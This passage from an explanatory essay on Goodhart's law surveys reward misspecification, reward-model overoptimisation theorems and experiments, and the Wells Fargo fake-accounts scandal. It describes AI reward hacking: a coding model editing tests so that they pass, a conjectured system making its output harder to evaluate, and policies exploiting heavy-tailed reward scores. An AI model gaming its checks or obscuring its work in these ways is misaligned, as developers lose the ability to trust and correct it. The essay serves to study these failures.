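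Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's research on electronic components firms fits this account. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two explanations, which the evidence can't distinguish. The first is that independent representatives profit from their customers' goodwill, so they may spend too much time on it unless sales also earn a large commission, which is costly to offer when sales are hard to measure. Employees don't have this distraction because the goodwill belongs to the firm. The second is that a firm can more easily stop its own staff from selling other companies' products.

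An employer who wants stronger incentives can stop tasks from competing for the same worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives. A school could employ separate teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking. A factory can't split speed and care between workers in this way, because both are part of doing the same piece of work. Employers can also ban competing activities. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, they impose more such rules where performance is hard to measure, so office bureaucracy may partly be a substitute for bonuses.

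The school could also hire a teacher who cares more about the unmeasured work. It would get more of that work, but the condition for a useful bonus would stay the same as long as the teacher still did both tasks. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about chief executives. In its model, a manager divides a fixed resource between profits and social impact. Profits are easier to measure, and the manager knows more than the board about how productive each use of the resource will be.

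Strong rewards for profit encourage the manager to use that knowledge, but they also draw too many resources towards profit. A manager biased towards social impact offsets this, so the board can keep the strong rewards. Too much bias destroys value, and firms that measure impact well have less need for the bias. Chaigneau and colleagues haven't tested this prediction on a sample of firms, but it gives boards an alternative to the weak incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

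### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

A principal could avoid this problem by rewarding everything that matters. Such an agreement, which economists call a *complete contingent contract*, would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that AI developers can't write complete rewards for much the same reasons that people can't write complete contracts.

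A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is an incomplete contract, because it doesn't say what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The people drafting a contract may not think of every possibility, or may decide that covering them all would cost too much. They may also omit a condition because no court could verify it. The equivalent for an AI developer is a reward that no known training method can implement. Drafters may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more, just as AI developers expect to revise a reward.

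Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, developers should look for the best incomplete reward they can write, as economists look for the best incomplete contract, and plan for what the reward leaves out.

The comparison between human contracts and reward functions has limits. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in a contract, so a buyer can usually refuse rotten peas even if the contract doesn't mention them. A reward function has no such background unless developers find a way to supply it. People also bargain and conceal information, while an AI system, at least in principle, has only the goal its designer gives it. Whether it has anything like a teacher's liking for the job is a separate question. But when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, doing well on one can mean doing badly on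 the other, even if the system never deceives anyone.

### How bad can an incomplete objective get?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer an analogy and don't predict how large the damage will be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot, which stands for any AI system, an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps increasing its score on that objective.

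*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places this work and the multitask model in the same principal–agent tradition. The teacher's tasks compete because effort is a burden, whereas the robot's attributes compete for resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designer wants advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being, and values the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and variety are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the robot's objective.

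Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 16. As the robot shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. The total then falls, returning to 16 when the first pair reaches 7 and the second falls to 1, and ending at about 14.1 when no variety or well-being is left. Pursuing the incomplete objective was useful for the first half of this process, and the harm came from continuing to pursue it, which is called overoptimisation.

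The loss in this example is limited, since pushing variety below zero would not free any more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where the robot can always gain something by reducing an attribute that its objective omits. The objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go. Two further conditions determine whether the loss is unlimited:

- For any level of value, the possible states of the world that are at least that good must form a *compact* set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly speaking, any sufficiently large change must be either impossible or bad.
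- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

If both conditions hold, the robot can push value down to any given level or below, provided the minimum for the omitted attribute is low enough. This is true of every incomplete objective that increases with the attributes it mentions, so choosing the attributes more carefully can't prevent it. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it, unlimited loss is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete objective.

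Compactness usually follows from diminishing returns. For example, suppose a site has only two attributes, clicks and well-being, both starting at zero, and each extra unit of clicks reduces well-being by one unit. If the site's value is −(2^−clicks + 2^−well-being), each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before. The value starts at −2 and falls to about −32 after the robot has moved 5 units from well-being to clicks, and to about −1,024 after 10 units.

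If well-being can't fall below −3, the loss stops at about −8. If the value were simply clicks plus well-being, it would stay at zero however far the robot went. So whether the loss grows without limit depends on how much there is to lose. A firm that counts only visits to its website has a limited amount at stake, because visits can't fall below zero, but its users' well-being may fall much further.

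### Changing the assumptions

The designer can control some of the theorem's assumptions. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any improvement in a suitably written objective is a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to arrange because the designer may not be able to list the attributes that the robot must leave alone.

The designer could instead update the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off, but these options alone do not guarantee a good outcome. A badly behaved robot might greatly reduce well-being for a tiny gain in clicks before the first update, so switching it off immediately would be safest.

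Updating the objective works better if the robot is *efficient*, meaning it gives up an omitted attribute only when the objective requires it. The designer then has to choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the value an attribute adds per unit of resources it uses. Small changes are guaranteed to be improvements, provided the designer updates the objective before the robot has gone too far.

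On the website with four attributes, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity at the start because there is little of them. The designer should reward these two until all four amounts reach 5, when the sensitivities are equal, and then stop. If the designer can update the objective and freeze the omitted attributes, the process can reach the best possible state. In that case, each objective should include the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, so that the robot moves resources from the lowest to the highest.

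These remedies require the designer to know a lot. In the model, the designer sees the full state of the world before each update and knows how much every attribute matters. The objective is incomplete only because the designer can't put everything into it. A school that can't observe higher-order thinking has a harder problem, since it wouldn't know when to change the bonus.

An objective can also do damage by rewarding something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives the right credit for reaching the final goal but also gives a little for an intermediate stage. Suppose a system earns 100 points for reaching the goal, but then has to start again from a state that takes a long time to leave, so it can reach the goal only once in every 1,000 steps. It averages 0.1 points per step. Now suppose the reward mistakenly gives 5 points for each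 step spent at the halfway stage. That is only a twentieth of the reward for success, but the system can collect it continually, so it scores far more by staying there and never reaching the goal.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI training. In the paper's version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and clarity, but the evaluator scores only some of them. The system behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of the evaluator's score and what the designer wants, with the weight on the score given by λ, a number between 0 and 1.

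Their first proposition states that the system will put too little effort into the qualities the evaluator doesn't score, and that the designer will get less than the best possible result. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally but only one is scored. If λ is ½, the evaluator gives the scored quality its true weight, and each quality improves with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality. This produces about 5% less total value than an even split, which would be best.

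This kind of loss may be common but not serious. Wang and Huang compare the system with an ideal division of effort, not with the same system before training, so their proof doesn't imply that training on the reward made its answers worse. The proposition also applies only when the ideal division puts some effort into every quality. If it puts none into the unscored quality, the system can match it exactly and lose nothing.

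Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index" for each quality, which is the weight the system gives it divided by the weight the designer gives it. Developers can often calculate how a reward model responds to a change in an answer, which an employer can seldom do for a performance review. But to calculate the index, developers also need to know what the designer values, and that is still difficult to measure.

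The index is also less precise than Wang and Huang claim. They state that a scored quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort if all qualities respond to effort in the same way. But because the qualities share a budget, such a quality can get too little effort when another has a much higher index. Suppose three qualities matter equally and have indexes of 1.1, 3 and 0.5. With the same square-root rule, the quality with an index of 1.1 gets about 12% of the effort instead of the third it should get, because the quality with an index of 3 gets most of the budget. The index can identify the qualities at greatest risk of too much or too little effort, but those in between need a full calculation.

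Their other proposition concerns AI systems that use tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because a system can use each tool correctly but combine them badly. If each tool and each pair adds exactly one quality, 10 tools produce 55 and 100 tools produce 5,050. An evaluator that covers five qualities per tool would check 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. The share falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

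The arithmetic is sound, but Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound. This conclusion depends on distortion always increasing as coverage falls, which their first proposition doesn't establish. Many of the unchecked combinations might also matter very little. They suggest testing the prediction by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluator doesn't score, but they report no such experiment. They also offer only an intuition for their claim that better evaluation and better training in what the designer wants reinforce each other.

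Wang and Huang label their most alarming claims as conjectures. They suggest that, up to some level of capability, a system will only shift effort towards what the evaluator scores. Above that level, it will also try to make its output harder to evaluate, because this brings more reward than improving the work further. Greater capability could then leave the designer worse off for a while. The argument assumes that evaluators cover less as systems become more capable, and that systems can gain by reducing this coverage further. Wang and Huang haven't proved in general that a single threshold exists.

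## Why does the gap between proxy and target grow under optimisation?

In the multitask model, the teacher's bonus did harm because the test left out part of the job. Even a proxy that leaves nothing out can diverge from its target. A recruitment test may be accurate for most applicants but inaccurate for the one with the highest score, and the more strictly a firm selects on the test, the more its hiring results depend on that applicant.

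### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant call the four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures require only that someone picks options by their scores. A causal failure also requires someone to change something in the world, and an adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. These failures often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a sales director promotes whoever had the best quarter out of 50 people. That person is probably good at selling but probably also had some luck, such as a large customer who was about to buy anyway. Similarly, a developer who generates 50 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score selects partly for quality and partly for scoring errors in the answer's favour. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure.

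*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship holds within the range where people observed it but not beyond it. A four-minute call to a call centre may be better handled than an eight-minute one, but hardly any problem can be solved in 20 seconds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example from AI. If the longer answers in a reward model's training data were always better, the model may keep scoring answers higher as they get longer, without limit. Optimising for that score can then produce answers far longer than any in the training data, where the extra length no longer helps.

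*Causal* failure occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the target but does not cause it. Suppose a shop's loyalty-card holders spend more than other customers because keen customers sign up. If the manager tells staff to sign everybody up, the shop will have more cardholders but about the same sales. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of this failure too. Long answers may tend to be good only because informative answers take more words, so padding would raise the score without improving the answer. Unlike in the extremal case, even the first extra sentences would not help.

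*Adversarial* failure occurs when another party's actions break the link between proxy and target. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a software firm pays testers for finding bugs and programmers for fixing them, a programmer could plant bugs and split the payments with a tester. A coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests could likewise edit the tests. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were not capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

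### The arithmetic of picking winners

Noise alone always produces a gap. Suppose a proxy equals the target plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected target for an option with a known score:

expected target = score × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

If the target and the error have equal variance, an option that scores 4 has an expected target value of 2 and an expected error of 2. The gap between the score and the expected target value is 0.5 at a score of 1 and 5 at a score of 10. If the error had three times the variance of the target, an option that scored 4 would have an expected target value of only 1.

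As the score rises, the gap grows, but the target value rises too. A firm that selects more strictly still gets better people, though they will be less good than their scores suggest. If the person it selects disappoints, that is not evidence that anyone cheated or that the firm should have selected less strictly.

The proxy also becomes less informative among the options that score highest on it. When the target and the proxy's error have equal variances, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.71 across all options, about 0.38 among the top 10% and about 0.30 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. A firm that checks its recruitment test only against the performance of people it hired may therefore wrongly conclude that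 the test is useless.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the law "benign" when the correlation between proxy and target declines but the target keeps rising. They show that this also occurs when the error is correlated with the target, provided the two are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error. In any jointly normal case, the expected target is a linear function of the proxy score. The line may slope down from the start if the proxy was always bad, but it can't change direction, so something else must explain a target that rises at first and later falls.

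### When large errors are common

One possible explanation is that the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are uncommon but not extremely rare. Financial returns are a well-known example. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

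Suppose 10,000 people apply to a firm and their ability is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test measures ability exactly, except that a clerk mistakenly adds 100 to 10 scores at random. If the firm hires the 1,000 people with the highest scores, their average ability is about 9.5. If it hires only the top 10, it gets the 10 people whose scores were mistyped, and their average ability is about 5, the same as if the firm had hired at random. A heavy-tailed distribution of errors is like a clerk who occasionally adds 1,000 or 10,000 as well, so raising the cutoff further still selects people with mistyped scores.

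El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed how different kinds of independent error affect selection when the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, which is on the borderline between light and heavy tails, the average target rises and then stays level as selection gets stricter. With power-law error, which has a heavy tail, it rises, drops sharply and returns to the average for all options. The correlation between proxy and target becomes negative among the top scorers, because an option with a low target needs a larger error to reach the selection threshold, and a power-law error that has to be large tends to overshoot by an amount proportional to its size.

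If the target has a power-law tail too, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When the target's tail is thicker, the proxy remains an excellent guide even at the extreme, because a very high score usually comes from a very high target value. A venture capital fund may be in this position if a few companies are worth thousands of times more than the rest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a practical rule from these results. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9, nobody should select more narrowly than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This is too strict as general advice because it comes from cases with thick-tailed error. When the error is independent and normal, stricter selection always raises the average target value.

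The harm from independent error is also limited, however heavy the error's tail. An option with a higher target value needs less error in its favour to reach any given proxy score, so it is at least as likely to reach that score as an option with a lower target value. The average target value among the selected options can therefore fall back to the average for all options, but not below it.

### When errors favour bad options

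Selection can do worse than a lottery only if large errors are more common among bad options. This is plausible in recruitment, since the applicants least suited to a job may have the most reason to invent qualifications. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. In this case, the average target value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

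In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the target can't fall below zero, and large errors tend to occur with low targets. Stricter selection pushes the average target towards zero and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling an already high selection threshold cuts the average target to about a quarter with one tail and to about an eighth with a lighter one. The example shows that the error's tail alone doesn't determine the outcome, but as a single constructed case, it doesn't show that lighter tails are usually worse.

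Stronger selection on a proxy can lower the average target value even when the errors are not heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the target has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for options whose target is below −1 or above 1. For those in between, it adds a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The average target is about 0.70 among options that score above 1.5, but about 0.43 among those that score above 2.5, because most of the very high scores belong to mediocre options with large positive errors. At extreme scores the average climbs back towards 1, since options close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach them, rather than returning to zero as the paper states. It still ends far below the best options available.

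### What a KL penalty can miss

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model where they can trust its reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the scores have a heavy tail. Their result concerns the existence of a bad *policy*, which is a rule for choosing outputs. It has these conditions:

- The proxy scores of the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed and have a finite average.
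- The score depends only on the finished text, as it usually does when developers train a chatbot on human feedback.

Under these conditions, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the target is light-tailed, the policy's average target value also approaches a limit no higher than the starting model's average.

For example, suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy gives an answer that scores above 1,000 once in every 100 replies and otherwise answers as before. This raises the average score by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the answer instead scores above 100,000 but appears once in every 10,000 replies, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0024. Almost every reply is the same as before, so the KL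 penalty is tiny, and the high average comes from a few absurd answers. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^−t, giving an answer that scores above 1,000 once in every 100 replies would produce a divergence of about 9.9.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow. A reward with an upper limit would rule out the problem. A model can produce only finitely many texts of a given length, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, although they can behave that way over the range that matters.

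Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a version of the Llama language model. Its results for random strings of text were less clear, while the smaller reward model's scores for random strings also looked roughly normal. The researchers then ran an automated search for text that Starling would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of replies would have produced a divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny share of possible texts, but neither reward model seems to meet the theorem's main condition.

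Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty lets the target rise without limit if the target has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the target. But the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation directly requires knowing the target's value at every level of optimisation pressure, which would take a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used the score of a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the target.

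The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, scored the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for high proxy scores and recorded how the gold score changed.

They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

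- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and between reward models. Broadly, α sets how steeply the gold score rises and β how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using results for n up to 1,000 and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

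For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15, which are invented values:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

The target peaks when d is 2 and the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 148 answers. Keeping the best of 16 gives 90% of the maximum gain. Keeping the best of 60,000 is only slightly better on the target than keeping the best of 4, although a developer who saw only the proxy score would think it far better.

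In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move it a long way. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the maximum gain from 1.4 to 1.8. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a lower β, while α stayed about the same.

Gao and colleagues interpret the formulas using Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional failure, and most of β to extremal failure. This fits the arithmetic above, in which independent normal noise reduces the gain but can't reverse it. However, Gao and colleagues didn't test the mechanisms separately.

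More data improved the proxy reward models, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model affected overoptimisation less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

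The best stopping point differs between methods. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain, so a divergence of 4 that marks the gold score's peak for best-of-n may be well short of the peak for reinforcement learning. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. If it has learned readers' preference for confident answers, a confident mistake would count as an improvement. The proxy and gold models also had similar designs and may have shared errors. The fall in the gold score therefore shows only part of what could go wrong with human feedback.

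### What later experiments added

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which adjust a language model using people's comparisons without first training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. A correction that discouraged long answers didn't remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

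*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a simple formula for the effect of more comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not found. In its theoretical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation doesn't raise this maximum unless the developer also collects more data. Even with more data, the maximum rises slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

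Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of their formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain and doesn't predict the fall after the peak. They used no human preferences and didn't train a language model against the proxies, so their evidence has the same main limitation as Gao and colleagues'.

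The cause of the decline is still uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested. Light-tailed error shouldn't produce a decline if it is independent of quality, so they suspect that the error depends on quality. Answers with large errors in their favour may have features that people dislike. They also allow that the reward models used by Gao and colleagues may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

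### Is any proxy safe at every level of pressure?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as safe, or *unhackable*, if no switch from one policy to another would raise a system's average reward under the proxy while lowering it under the target. If such a switch exists, the two reward functions are a *hackable* pair.

Their impossibility result is that, when the system can use any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does or gives all of them the same score. A proxy of the second kind is useless. The result doesn't cover a system that has to choose from a short fixed list, as this example shows:

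| Plan | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

If these three plans are the only options, no switch between them raises the proxy while lowering the target, so the proxy is unhackable even though it gives B and C the same score. Suppose the system can also mix plans, using A 40% of the time and C 60%. This mixture has an average target of 2.2 and an average proxy of 1.6. Switching from it to B raises the proxy to 2 but lowers the target to 2, so the proxy is now hackable.

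The theorem proves that a harmful switch exists, but whether training leads a system to make it depends on where the system starts and which way it moves. A system that started with A and maximised the proxy would end up with B or C, both of which are improvements.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain that movement geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's average reward is how far the policy lies in that direction.

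A walker wants to go east (the target) but has instructions to go north-east (the proxy). At first, every step north-east also takes the walker further east. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs north-north-west. Each metre along the fence in that direction takes the walker 0.38 metres further north-east, which counts as progress, but also 0.38 metres further west. If the fence had run north-north-east, following it would have taken the walker further east.

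The instruction stands for the proxy, east for the target, and the fence for a limit on what the system can do. If the proxy and target are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the shape, the target rises until the first fence. After that it may fall, and each new fence brings another risk of a fall, though a smaller angle makes one less likely. The error is fixed from the start, and the harm comes from running out of ways to raise the proxy that also raise the target. The same thing happened with the recommendation website, which had limited resources to divide.

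Karwowski and colleagues then counted how often the target fell in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They created proxies by blending the true reward with a random one. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 trials. This figure includes any fall, however small, and would change with a different selection of worlds and proxies. The result is a useful correction to the slogan that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, but it can't be used to estimate how often language models or bonus schemes fail.

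Optimising a proxy often makes the target decline, but not always. A decline is least likely when the proxy's errors are small and unrelated to the target, and when the easiest ways to raise the proxy also raise the target. It becomes more likely if the proxy overrates the worst options most, or if the only remaining ways to raise the proxy lower the target. The amount of optimisation also matters, since the same reward model can be useful for choosing among 16 answers but misleading for choosing among 60,000.

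## How do employees respond when a measure becomes a target?

Employees can usually see what a measure is for, and they can choose how to respond when a manager turns it into a target. A call handler with a bonus for short calls could respond in four ways:

| Response | What the call handler does | Average call length | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Learns the products and finds answers faster | Falls | More |
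| Shifting effort | Hurries callers and stops checking that the answer worked | Falls | Fewer |
| Manipulating the record | Logs each call as two calls | Falls | No change |
| Surrogation | Comes to believe that a short call is a good call | Usually falls | Usually fewer |

A manager who sees only the average can't tell shifted effort, manipulation and surrogation apart. Employees can shift effort without being dishonest, as the teacher in the multitask model does. Manipulation falsifies the record, as when hospital staff misreport waiting times or teachers change pupils' test answers. Surrogation is a change in what the employee believes, so it may continue after the bonus ends, whereas a handler who logs calls twice for the money would then have no reason to carry on.

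### Wells Fargo's sales goals

From at least 2000 until 2016, Wells Fargo, an American bank, published a "cross-sell" ratio, the number of accounts and other products it had sold per household. The bank told investors that it sold customers only what they needed and that the rising ratio showed this strategy was working. It later admitted, in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, that its retail division had pushed staff to sell in volume, often with little regard for whether customers needed the products or would use them.

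By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the goals were far too high to meet with products that customers wanted. Many customers already had the basic products, and demand had changed. Managers responded by putting more pressure on staff, many of whom expected a bad review or dismissal if they fell short. Fear seems to have mattered at least as much as bonuses. When the bank's investigators examined the problem in 2004, employees in almost every case said they had cheated to keep their jobs, according to the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The notice contains allegations against five former executives.

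Staff called what they did "gaming". They opened accounts and ordered cards in existing customers' names without permission, sometimes forging signatures. They persuaded other customers, including friends and relatives, to open accounts that nobody would use. The OCC also describes "sandbagging", in which staff delayed opening an account a customer had requested so that it would count towards the next period's sales.

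The bank had rules about which sales earned credit, but staff could satisfy many of them without the customer:

- A new deposit account had to contain money, so staff moved some in from the customer's other accounts, which they called "simulated funding".
- An online banking profile required an active debit card, so staff made up PINs to activate cards that customers had not requested.
- A bill payment service had to make a payment, so staff encouraged customers to make token ones.

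Some employees also replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones. This kept customers from discovering the accounts and prevented the bank from contacting them for satisfaction surveys. The surveys could have been an independent check on the sales figures, but they relied on contact details that the employees being checked could change.

The way the bank set its goals made the problem worse, because each year of cheating made it harder to stop. The bank usually asked for more sales than the year before and rarely allowed for fake ones in the previous total. Suppose a branch reports 100 sales, of which 10 are fake, and has to report 110 the next year. To reach that goal without cheating, it must raise its real sales from 90 to 110, an increase of 22% instead of 10%.

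In 2013 the cross-sell ratio rose by 0.11, and the bank announced a record. The bank produced 0.04 of that increase by adding a type of money transfer account to the calculation without telling investors. The other 0.07 came from accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year.

Senior staff later developed a measure called "active cross-sell", which left out unused products. They found that as many as 10% of the accounts in the published ratio had gone unused for a year. The bank considered publishing the new measure but never did, partly because executives feared investors would ask about past sales practices. This fits Goodhart's remark that authorities may keep a broken proxy because they want to be seen to succeed.

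### How many accounts, and what it cost the bank

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another US regulator, published the first official figures, which came from the bank's own analysis of May 2011 to July 2015. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016), employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred fees, totalling about $2 million. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees over improper sales.

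A wider review, covering January 2009 to September 2016, raised the total of suspect accounts to about 3.5 million, according to Fortune's *The Wells Fargo Fake Accounts Scandal Just Got a Lot Worse* (2017). Part of the increase came from a change of method. Fox Business' *Wells Fargo's Sales-Scandal Tally Grows to Around 3.5 Million Accounts* gives a new figure of 2.55 million for the original period, up from 2.1 million. The review covered more than 165 million accounts, so about 2% were suspect. This percentage is a poor guide to the amount of gaming, because some suspect accounts may have been genuine and the review was not designed to find accounts that customers had agreed to open but didn't need.

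The CFPB (2016) fined the bank $100 million, and the bank also paid $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to the City and County of Los Angeles. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle further criminal and civil investigations, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the criminal case if the bank met certain conditions for three years (the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*). That sum included a $500 million penalty for misleading investors with the inflated ratio, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, describes in *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020).

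Leaders of Wells Fargo's retail division had told the board that the cause was individual misconduct. The scale and length of the problem make this hard to believe. The bank admitted that thousands of employees had broken the law or sold worthless products, and the OCC alleges that hundreds of thousands took part in some form of misconduct. In the *Board Report*, the bank's independent directors blamed the sales culture and the way managers judged performance. When the bank tightened its controls, sales growth slowed, and the cross-sell ratio levelled off and then fell in 2014, which is also some evidence against the leaders' explanation.

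The goals probably produced some real sales too. The OCC claims that the pressure brought in more legitimate business than the bank could otherwise have won, and that this made the model so profitable. If so, the executives had a financial reason to tolerate the fraud, and comparing profits from before and after the goals were introduced would have made the goals look successful. The bank abolished product sales goals for its retail staff in 2016.

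### Token leaderboards

AI models process text in units called *tokens*, each about four characters long. AI companies often charge by the token, so employers can easily see how many each employee uses. By 2026 several technology companies were treating this number as a sign of how well their staff had adopted AI. Using tokens mainly to raise the number became known as "tokenmaxxing".

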